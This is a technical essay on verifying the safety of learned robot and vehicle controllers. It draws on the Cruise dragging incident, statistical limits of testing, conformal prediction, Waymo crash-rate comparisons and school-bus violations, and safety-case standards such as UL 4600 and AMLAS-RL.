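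To determine where the impact had occurred, the collision software looked up the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was then so close to the car that the lidar sensors (which measure distance with lasers) detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one it ordered the car to stop at the edge of the outermost lane.

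The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or actuator and no software fault that could have contributed. The software lacked her position, which it needed to avoid dragging her. A better classifier would not have helped, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person.

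Pulling over is usually sensible. A car that stands in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, and it can block an ambulance. Suppose waiting there for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious crash, and pulling over removes this risk. If driving with somebody under the car would do about as much harm as that crash, pulling over is better only when the probability that somebody is there is below 1 in 10,000. After a car has brushed the mirror of a parked van, the probability may well be that low. But the Cruise car had just struck something that its software was supposed to treat as a person, and the software could no longer locate that person.

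The two cars could be standing in the same spot, at rest and with an empty road ahead. They differ in the last few seconds of their trajectories and in the space under the car, which its lidar could not sense properly. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

A minimal risk condition is not necessarily the least risky option available. As Koopman points out, SAE J3016, which defines the term for automated vehicles, describes a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. That definition covers only crashes that may still happen, so it gives no guidance for when someone is already under the car.

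California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the same defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

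Cruise changed the collision software and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This shows that the update corrects the one trajectory that is already known. The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which cites the recall and notes that Cruise had since ceased operations.

### What a certificate for a fallback has to state

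A fallback is itself a controller, so its certificate needs assumptions and a guarantee like any other. Let $h$ be everything the machine has recorded up to the moment when the fallback starts. The certificate could state that for every $h$ in some set $H$,

$$P(\text{nobody hurt, in } M \text{ by time } T,\ \text{and in } M \text{ until release} \mid h)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $M$ is the set of states that count as safe, $T$ is the time allowed and $\delta$ is the permitted risk. "Release" is the moment when somebody or something entitled to do so ends the fallback. Here are the entries for three machines:

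| | Wheeled robot brakes | Humanoid halts and stands | Car pulls over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from | A large enough gap | States in which the coming steps can still catch the body | States in which nobody is touching the car or lying under it |
| Depends on | Brakes and a dry floor | Motor power, balance sensors, the balancing policy and room for the feet | Steering, a correct map, and a view of the road and of everything close to the car |
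| Time | About 1 s from 1.0 m/s | Up to 1.3 s, including detection | Several seconds |
| Evidence that it worked | The wheels have stopped | The robot is upright and has stopped swaying | The car is out of traffic and everyone nearby is accounted for |

The first row is useful only if the machine can tell at run time whether it applies. It is reasonable to require that nobody is touching the car before it pulls over, but the Cruise software could not reliably check this. When the sensors cannot see under the car, the lack of a detection there is weak evidence that nobody is there. Koopman would require the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, to be unambiguous before the car moves. Under that rule, a person disappearing from the tracking data after an impact is a reason to stay put.

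The time matters because the conditions must hold until the fallback has finished. A humanoid that needs 1.3 s to come to rest must start stopping while it can still balance for that long, just as a safety filter must switch to its backup trajectory while that trajectory is still safe. The humanoid must then keep balancing as long as somebody is in the cell. Unlike an arm, which stays where it is without power, a standing robot can fall an hour later if its software crashes or its battery runs out.

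The check that confirms the fallback's result should also not depend on the data used to select the fallback. At Cruise, the tracking data that had lost the pedestrian also determined the type of collision, so one error led directly to the next. The wheel sensors, which measured something different, ended the manoeuvre, but they showed only that a wheel was slipping, which was not enough to conclude that the pedestrian was clear of the car.

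### Halting, sitting down and calling for help

The controlled halt is the most developed option for a humanoid, and the twelve trials show that it can work. One way to improve it is to add a *safe-stoppability monitor*, which is described by Ding and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop it. The monitor is a neural network that estimates whether the robot can still reach a balanced standstill and triggers the halt before that becomes impossible. They acknowledge that a monitor trained on data gives a degree of confidence rather than a failure rate that a certifier could use.

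A supported posture would remove the need to keep balancing. The robot could halt, lower itself until it sits or kneels, and then switch off its motors. This would fit Stop Category 1 of the machinery standard EN 60204-1, a controlled stop followed by the removal of power. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing halt to the same category, although their robot keeps the power on to hold its position. But the robot has to balance while it lowers itself, and it needs free floor space. If a care home resident is leaning on it, sitting down would take away her support, so it would have to stay upright until she has let go or a carer has taken her arm. A frame or an overhead tether could catch the robot without the robot having to act, but it would also restrict where the robot can go.

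Remote staff can supply judgement that the software lacks, if the machine waits for them. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes in the report that Cruise filed, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The car had stood still for a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for the staff, even if that blocked the lane. A rule that forbids any movement for ten seconds after an impact would have given them time to connect, though perhaps not to reach a decision.

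Remote staff can also be wrong. They described the crash as a minor collision, and the 14-second video that the car sent them three minutes later did not include the dragging. It was 3:45 the next morning before a Cruise director posted in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. Remote staff also cannot help when the radio link is down, or catch a humanoid that will hit the floor within a second. The machine needs a safe way to wait for their answer, which is another fallback with its own conditions.

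Cruise's cars also had *staged degradation*, a scale of five states with a response for each. In the mildest, the car had a harmless malfunction and could finish its shift. In the third, it was to pull over. In the fifth, after a total loss of its main driving functions, it was to stop quickly in its lane. The scale measured how well the car could still drive, so a fully working car with a person underneath did not register on it until her body made a wheel slip. The slip triggered a stop. Koopman reports that without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, five times as far as it did.

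A better scale would also account for the information the machine has about the people near it and, when that information is uncertain, select the response that relies on the fewest assumptions. For a car that has just hit something, that response is normally to stay where it is with its hazard lights on. A humanoid has no equivalent response, because standing requires a working balancing policy, sitting requires time and clear floor space, and falling safely requires that nobody is within reach. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend limiting its walking speed so that it can recover its balance, and treating a fault in the balancing policy as a fall that physical measures must make harmless. In practice, that means keeping people farther away than the robot is tall.

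## What can tests and operating records show about trajectories not yet seen?

Tests and operating records can put an upper limit on how often future runs will fail, as long as those runs resemble the recorded ones. The limit depends mostly on the number of independent runs, and for the most serious failures there are usually too few.

### Counting runs

Suppose each run of the care robot ends in contact with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without contact is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

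$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without contact, the limit is 1%. A care home that wants a limit of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 runs without contact, or about 47,000 runs if one of them ends in contact.

The rule gives a sense of how much some of the tests in earlier sections can support:

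| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 stops by the humanoid after losing its radio link | 22% |
| 300 simulated robot tasks with adjusted layouts | 1.0% |
| 1,670 recoveries by Auto GCAS, counted singly | 0.18% |
| The same recoveries, counted as 103 test flights | 2.9% |

The last two rows describe the same tests of the fighter aircraft's ground-avoidance system, but their limits differ by a factor of 16. If faults occur at random in each manoeuvre, all 1,670 manoeuvres count as separate evidence. But recoveries on the same flight share a pilot, an aircraft and the day's weather, so repeating the manoeuvre on that flight adds little evidence about a fault that depends on one of these.

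The same problem is worse for control steps. A five-hour recording of the care robot contains 180,000 steps. If the steps were independent, a recording without contact would put an upper bound of 1% on the risk of contact in a one-minute run, just as 300 separate runs would. But the robot may have met only ten residents in those five hours. If one resident in 20 walks in a way that makes the robot hit her, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does, in which case the recording will show no such contact however many steps it contains. For a fault of this kind, even 300 runs with the same ten residents amount to about ten trials.

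The best-known calculation for cars uses miles in place of runs. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, they took a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and a confidence of 95%. The rule of three then gives

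$$\frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years.

Even that would only show that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Suppose their true fatality rate is 20% lower. To distinguish it from the human rate at the same confidence, the fleet would have to drive some 6 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 68 deaths. The fleet would still have only a 50% chance of showing this difference. Kalra and Paddock estimated that various safety claims would require between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

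Jackson and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that statistical testing ignores how a system is built. This keeps the evidence independent of the designers, but also prevents them from using their knowledge of the system to support the claim or to aim tests at the design's weakest points.

### Calibrating a prediction for a whole run

The corridor proof required the robot to slow down far from a resident because it allowed for her fastest possible approach. The robot could keep a smaller distance if it could predict her path and had a limit on how wrong the prediction might be. *Conformal prediction* derives such a limit from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution.

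Suppose a network predicts where the resident will be at each of the next 20 ticks, two seconds in all. The engineers record 99 calibration runs not used to train the network. They score each run by the largest distance between the predicted and true positions at any of the 20 ticks, then sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 0.5 m. In the next run, there is at least a 95% probability that the resident will stay within 0.5 m of her predicted position at all 20 ticks.

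The reason is a simple argument about ranks. Add the next run to the 99 and assume that all 100 are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they might have occurred is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). With probability 95% it is among the 95 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. For $n$ calibration runs and a permitted risk $\delta$, the rank to take is

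$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

If $k$ is greater than $n$, there are too few runs to give a limit. A risk of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

Giving each whole run a single score requires fewer runs than calibrating each tick separately. Separate calibration, as in Ray's stepwise guarantee, leaves a permitted risk of only 0.25% for each of the 20 ticks. That requires at least 399 runs, and with exactly 399 the limit at each tick is the largest error seen there. But with a single score, one radius has to cover every tick, although predictions two seconds ahead are usually much worse than predictions a tenth of a second ahead. Dividing each error by its typical size at that tick, estimated from separate data, lets the radius grow with time while keeping a single score per run.

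The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future runs. With 99 runs, the engineers have about a 2.5% chance of drawing a set that gives true coverage below 90%. The guarantee is also an average over residents, so if the network predicts badly for the few who use a walking frame, most of the permitted misses may involve them.

Conformal prediction also requires many runs. An engineer who wants a conformal limit with a one-in-10,000 risk of a miss needs at least 9,999 calibration runs. A miss, in which the resident leaves the predicted region, is less serious than a contact because the resident may leave on the side away from the robot.

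### When the robot's use of the prediction changes behaviour

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it still requires the next run to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. It can fail when new residents arrive, when a corridor is refurbished, or when the robot starts using the calibrated radius to decide where to drive.

Suppose the engineers recorded the 99 runs with a cautious controller that stayed 1.5 m from everyone, and most residents walked straight on. The new controller relies on the 0.5 m radius and passes much closer. Some residents now step aside or stop, which the network did not predict, and the errors grow to 0.8 m. Recalibrating on these runs gives a larger radius, so the robot keeps farther away and people change how they walk again. The controller changes the distribution that its own guarantee assumes, which is called *policy-induced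 shift*. Unlike the compounding error of imitation learning, it can occur even when the robot's own motion is perfect throughout.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the controller, including the radius, and collect new runs with it. These runs are valid evidence about that controller, but the robot has to make them before the controller has a guarantee, and any later change to the radius means collecting new runs again.

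A second approach limits how strongly people can react. Let $r$ be the radius the controller has been using, and $r'$ the one the engineers want to use. Assume that the switch changes the score of any run by at most $\kappa\,|r'-r|$. If calibration under the old radius gave a limit $q$, the new radius is justified when

$$r' \ \ge\ q + \kappa\,|r'-r| .$$

With $r = 0.8$ m, $q = 0.5$ m and $\kappa = 0.5$, the robot may reduce its radius to 0.6 m. The engineers can then record new runs at 0.6 m and repeat the calculation. If the robot starts with too small a radius, such as 0.3 m, the same formula requires 0.7 m. When the starting radius is too small and $\kappa$ is 1 or more, no radius satisfies the formula, because each increase could add at least as much error as it covers. The weak point is the value of $\kappa$, which is a claim about how residents react and needs its own evidence.

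The engineers can also limit how much more frequent any kind of run becomes. If no kind of run is more than three times as likely under the new controller, a 5% risk of a miss becomes at most 15%. To keep the risk at 5%, the engineers calibrate for a third of that, which takes at least 59 runs instead of 19. This helps against a moderate change in habits, but gives no protection if the new controller provokes something that never happened before, such as a resident grabbing a robot that passes within reach. Ray's two systems, which looked identical until a gate blocked them, fail this condition for the same reason.

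*Adaptive conformal prediction* needs no model of how people react, because it changes the radius as the runs come in. After each run, the robot sets

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \eta\,(m - 0.05),$$

where $m$ is 1 if the resident left the region during the run and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.1$ m, a miss enlarges the radius by 9.5 cm and a run without one shrinks it by 0.5 cm. Adding up the changes over $N$ runs gives

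$$\text{average miss rate} = 0.05 + \frac{r_N - r_0}{\eta N}.$$

If the radius always stays between 0 and 2 m, the average miss rate over 1,000 runs is within two percentage points of 5%, however people respond. But this guarantee covers only the average over many runs, and the robot learns only from its misses. It could miss several times in a row in the week after a new resident moves in and still meet its target for the year.

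### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can supply more runs than any real corridor, but when failures are rare, nearly all runs in an ordinary random simulation end safely and reveal little about failures. In Bak and Tran's simulations of aircraft collision avoidance, about one encounter in 21 million was unsafe when the aircraft also approached each other vertically. *Importance sampling* simulates dangerous conditions more often than they would normally occur, then weights the results to correct for the difference.

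Suppose contact occurs in the care robot's simulator when a resident steps out, which happens in one run in 100, and the detector fails to see her for a full second, which happens in one such case in 1,000. The true risk is one in 100,000. The engineers instead simulate both events with probability one half. Each contact then counts only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5}\times\frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.00004$$

of a contact. A quarter of the runs end in contact, so the estimate is $0.25 \times 0.00004$, again one in 100,000. A thousand runs suffice to get it right to within about 5%, where ordinary simulation would need 33 million.

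This calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss anyone who steps out. If it misses one in 20 of the residents who come through that door, because most of them walk bent over a frame, the risk is 50 times as high. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

*Splitting* keeps the original probabilities. The simulator saves the state of each run when the gap falls below 2 m, starts many copies from those states with new random events, does the same for copies that get below 1 m, and so on down to contact. If one run in ten passes each of four stages, the overall risk is one in 10,000, though no stage had to produce an event rarer than one in ten. The method works well when danger builds up gradually, but badly when a run looks normal until the last moment, as when a detector suddenly loses a person at close range.

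Engineers have to show that the simulator matches the corridor closely enough. Suppose the simulated risk is one accident in 100,000 runs. The simulator could still be missing a kind of accident that happens at least that often in reality. By the rule of three, ruling this out takes 300,000 real runs without such an accident. Engineers can reduce this number by checking the parts of the simulator separately, such as braking distances and the detector's miss rate for different people. They then need an argument that the parts combine in reality as they do in the simulator.

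Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less evidence than showing that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The system showed 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. A system with that crash rate has a 95% chance of crashing at least once in its first 1,000 miles, so a short test is enough to reject it. Completing those 1,000 miles without a crash would have ruled out only systems with a crash rate about this high or higher.

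### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the largest public record of a learned driving system operating without a driver. Waymo reports 271.3 million *rider-only* miles, with nobody in the driver's seat, through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, whoever was at fault:

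| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the Waymo crash counts, about 3, 80 and 183, with the human rates taken as exact. They account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

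The human benchmark is the difficult part of the comparison because Waymo has to report far more minor crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, than people report to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook. Its human benchmark uses police records from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the finding that Waymo's rate is much lower doesn't depend on the correction.

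The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, which gives a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

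Both analyses find a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but they use very different human rates. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo weights the benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Their method probably makes a fleet that drives mainly in dense districts look less safe than it is. By their count, Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 76% below it in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3% above, but that figure is based on two crashes.

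Small numbers of crashes limit other comparisons too. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 to the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's cars might therefore have hit cyclists at a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's larger data set has nine crashes that injured cyclists, while the benchmark predicts 65, so the additional miles seem to have been enough to show a lower rate. It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, with nine recorded against an expected 13.

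Deaths are rarer still. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and a national fatality rate. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't list them separately. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about one would be expected in Waymo's first 50 million miles, so having none was unremarkable. About six would be expected in 271 million miles, and only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower.

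Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover crashes that people cause, so they can't reveal kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers rarely have, such as those in which the car drives off with a pedestrian underneath it.

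Another criticism is that Waymo's cars are often empty when they crash, so fewer people can get hurt. About half the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect from crashes of several companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers, in 28% of driverless crashes, and in 44% of driverless crashes in which the car was occupied. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Since airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can explain only a small part of Waymo's overall result.

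Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis increase traffic. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cancel its safety gain, but this is the wrong calculation. At its rate of injury crashes, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injuries rose, but if it replaced none, every mile it drove would add some risk.

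They also point out that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a system "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. In other studies, it compares its software with an attentive, sober driver, but a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

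All these analyses depend on reports that the companies write. Jang used a language model to code the crash descriptions and compared the results with separate data on where the vehicles were damaged. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the description in only seven. Jang suggests that the model adopted the operator's account of events. People who read the same descriptions may be more sceptical, but they can't recover facts that the operator left out. Companies other than Waymo publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

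### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars failing to do so, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles for the update, which they had already received.

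None of these incidents affected Waymo's crash rate, because no car hit anyone. In one, a car drove on while a student was still in the road.

Even a fault that did injure children could be hidden by the average crash rate. Suppose passing stopped school buses led to one serious injury per 50 million miles. Waymo's total would rise from about three serious crashes to about eight, still about 85% below the human benchmark, even though every car in the fleet had the same dangerous fault. To detect it, one has to count encounters with stopped school buses and in how many of them the car remained stopped.

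Detecting the fault also requires following the car's trajectory through the whole encounter, because the car must remain stopped until the bus turns off its signals. A test that checked only whether the car recognised the bus, or whether it stopped, would have recorded a success in many of these cases.

The same event occurred in another way on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which lends some support to Waymo's claim that people do worse, although one of the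 five was following the Waymo. The assistant's mistake means that a certificate for this manoeuvre has to cover the remote staff as well, because a change to the car's software may not prevent their mistakes.

Early evidence on whether the update worked was unclear. The school district reported five violations in November, after a letter from Waymo about software updates. But Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates that letter to 5 November, so some of the violations may have come before the update of 17 November. Later evidence is more troubling. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had fixed the fault, because most of the known incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for completing it. Waymo says it has made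 significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because someone has to record and report a violation before it can lead to a citation.

### After an update

Waymo's published rates combine driverless miles from all its software versions. The company says that splitting the record would leave too few miles per version to draw conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It decides whether each new version is ready through a separate pre-release review that includes a safety case. The pooled rate can therefore show that Waymo's process has produced safe versions so far, but it doesn't measure the safety of a new version.

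Part of the old evidence can carry over if an update changes little. Suppose the new version would behave differently from the old one in a share $s$ of runs, and let $p_c$ be its failure rate in those runs. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{failure}) \ \le\ P_{\text{old}}(\text{failure}) + s\,p_c .$$

If the care robot completed 300 runs without contact before the update, the first term is at most 1%. With $s = 2\%$ and no new tests, $p_c$ could be as high as 1, and the overall limit rises to 3%. If the engineers then complete 300 runs without contact of the kind the update affects, $p_c$ is at most 1% and the overall limit falls to 1.02%. (The limits on the first term and on $p_c$ each have 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.) A small update therefore requires few new tests, if someone can identify the situations it affects.

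Engineers can use recordings to check new software by feeding it the measurements from old runs and comparing its commands with the old ones. The recording remains valid until the first different command, because up to that point the robot would have moved the same way and people would have seen the same behavior. After that, the resident might have reacted differently.

For a hand-written rule about school buses, this may leave nearly all the old runs intact. A retrained network will change almost every command slightly, so $s$ is close to 1 and the formula is useless. The engineers then need either a proof that the loop keeps small differences small or a new set of runs.

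The surroundings and hardware can also change while the software stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem for their layered contracts that guarantees gradually weaken as conditions drift during deployment. A care home has new residents every few months, and the robot's brakes wear, so a record from two years ago may describe a different loop.

The school-bus update needs only a modest number of new trials. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation. The company said in January 2026 that its cars met school buses thousands of times a week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). At 3,000 a week, the test would take ten weeks, but someone would have to check every encounter, not only those recorded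 by a bus camera.

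## How do standards and regulators accept a learned control loop?

Standards and regulators accept a learned control loop mostly by judging a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also look at how the developer works and expect monitoring once the system is in service. No single proof or test could replace the argument, because each covers only part of the loop. For example, the proof that the care robot can stop in time depends on its detector seeing the resident, and even thousands of detector tests do not show whether the brakes work.

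### From a hazard to a requirement

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

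Suppose the care home accepts contact while moving in at most one run in 10,000. The top claim is that the robot meets this limit inside its ODD, which consists of this home's corridors with dry floors and the lights on. The corridor proof then supplies much of the argument. If the robot detects the resident in time, the brakes deliver 1 m/s², nobody moves in a way the design excludes and the computer works as intended, the robot never touches anyone while moving. A contact therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, and the engineers can divide the permitted risk among them:

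| What fails | Permitted, per 100,000 runs | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a resident too late | 4 | Recorded encounters | Comparison with the laser scanner |
| The brakes deliver less than 1 m/s² | 2 | Brake tests on the home's floors | Comparison of commanded and measured braking |
| Somebody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s or appears too close | 2 | Measurements of how residents walk and come through doors | Log of walking speeds |
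| A computer, cable or program fails | 2 | Failure rates and software verification | Self-tests |

The sum of the four chances is an upper limit even when failures coincide, so the division is still valid if one power fault disables both the brakes and the detector.

Next, the engineers turn the first row into a requirement on the neural network. If a resident is in the robot's way in one run in ten, the detector may be late in at most

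$$\frac{4/100{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{2{,}500}$$

of these encounters. "Late" also needs a definition. At its top speed of 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 2.1 m to stop for somebody who approaches at 1.6 m/s. If the camera can make people out from 5 m away, the two close the distance between 5 m and 2.1 m in 1.1 seconds, during which the camera takes eleven images. The requirement is that the detector reports the resident in at least one of these images in all but one encounter in 2,500. A separate requirement, on the tracking software, is that it does not lose her again before the robot has stopped.

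The requirement is set per encounter instead of per image because misses tend to come in bursts. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the requirement is met takes 7,500 recorded encounters without a late report.

A reviewer might object that few of the recorded residents used a walking frame. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, such an objection is a *defeater*, which the developer has to answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars. The objection about walking frames could invalidate the claim. If one encounter in 20 involves a walking frame and the detector is late in one in 100 of those, those encounters alone produce five late reports per 10,000 encounters overall, and the requirement allows four.

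### What the main standards require

Each row of the table belongs to a different tradition of safety engineering. For road vehicles, Chen and colleagues describe how the relevant ISO documents build on one another. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, starts from the safety case.

| Document | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis and control of hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems fail | A network that works as designed and still misses somebody |
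| ISO 21448 | The same for hazards without a fault, which come from the limits of sensors, algorithms or the specification | How much risk from situations nobody has thought of is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A safety lifecycle for AI components, with checks on training and test data and monitoring in use | Which measurements of a network justify a given risk in the loop |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | A common framework for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, from design to operation | Which evidence is enough for a particular car |
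| UL 4600 | A complete safety case that independent assessors can examine | The pass mark, which the developer has to propose and defend |

If the care robot were a car, ISO 26262 would cover the last row of its risk table and most of the brake row. The late detector would fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. None of the five documents contains the figure of one encounter in 2,500, or a method for producing it for every system. An engineer can follow all of them and still choose a bad number, so an assessor has to read the argument as well as check for compliance. Chen and colleagues add that it is difficult to justify a car driven by a single network by standards alone, because there is a lack of validated standards for that technology.

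### What reinforcement learning changes

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers in building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a standard argument with their own evidence, and if a later stage fails, they return to an earlier one.

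The original method is for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Its data stage checks whether those examples are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so there is no fixed set of examples to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to this setting under the name AMLAS-RL.

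Moving from learned perception to learned control first changes the requirements. Engineers can specify the right output of a person detector for a given image, but they usually cannot label a single command from a driving policy as safe or unsafe, so the policy's requirements have to cover sequences of steps. If the policy controls the whole vehicle, its requirements become the same as the system's.

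The data stage produces three plans instead of datasets, one each for training, the developers' own tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until the policy is finished. The four questions about data now apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the whole operating environment. The developers also have to document the reward, because a policy may score well through behavior that nobody wanted. After deployment, the error log has to record sequences of states, since one wrong command rarely explains a crash.

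Imrie and colleagues try this out on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that might damage its load. The policy trained for 500 episodes, with these results:

| | Required | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
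|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in risky zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed every test until the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, where it failed two of the three requirements. A probabilistic model of the loop, built from 5,000 further missions, had not revealed the problem either, because it also averaged over random starts. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the data stage and revise their plans. The example is a good argument for independent tests that target difficult situations.

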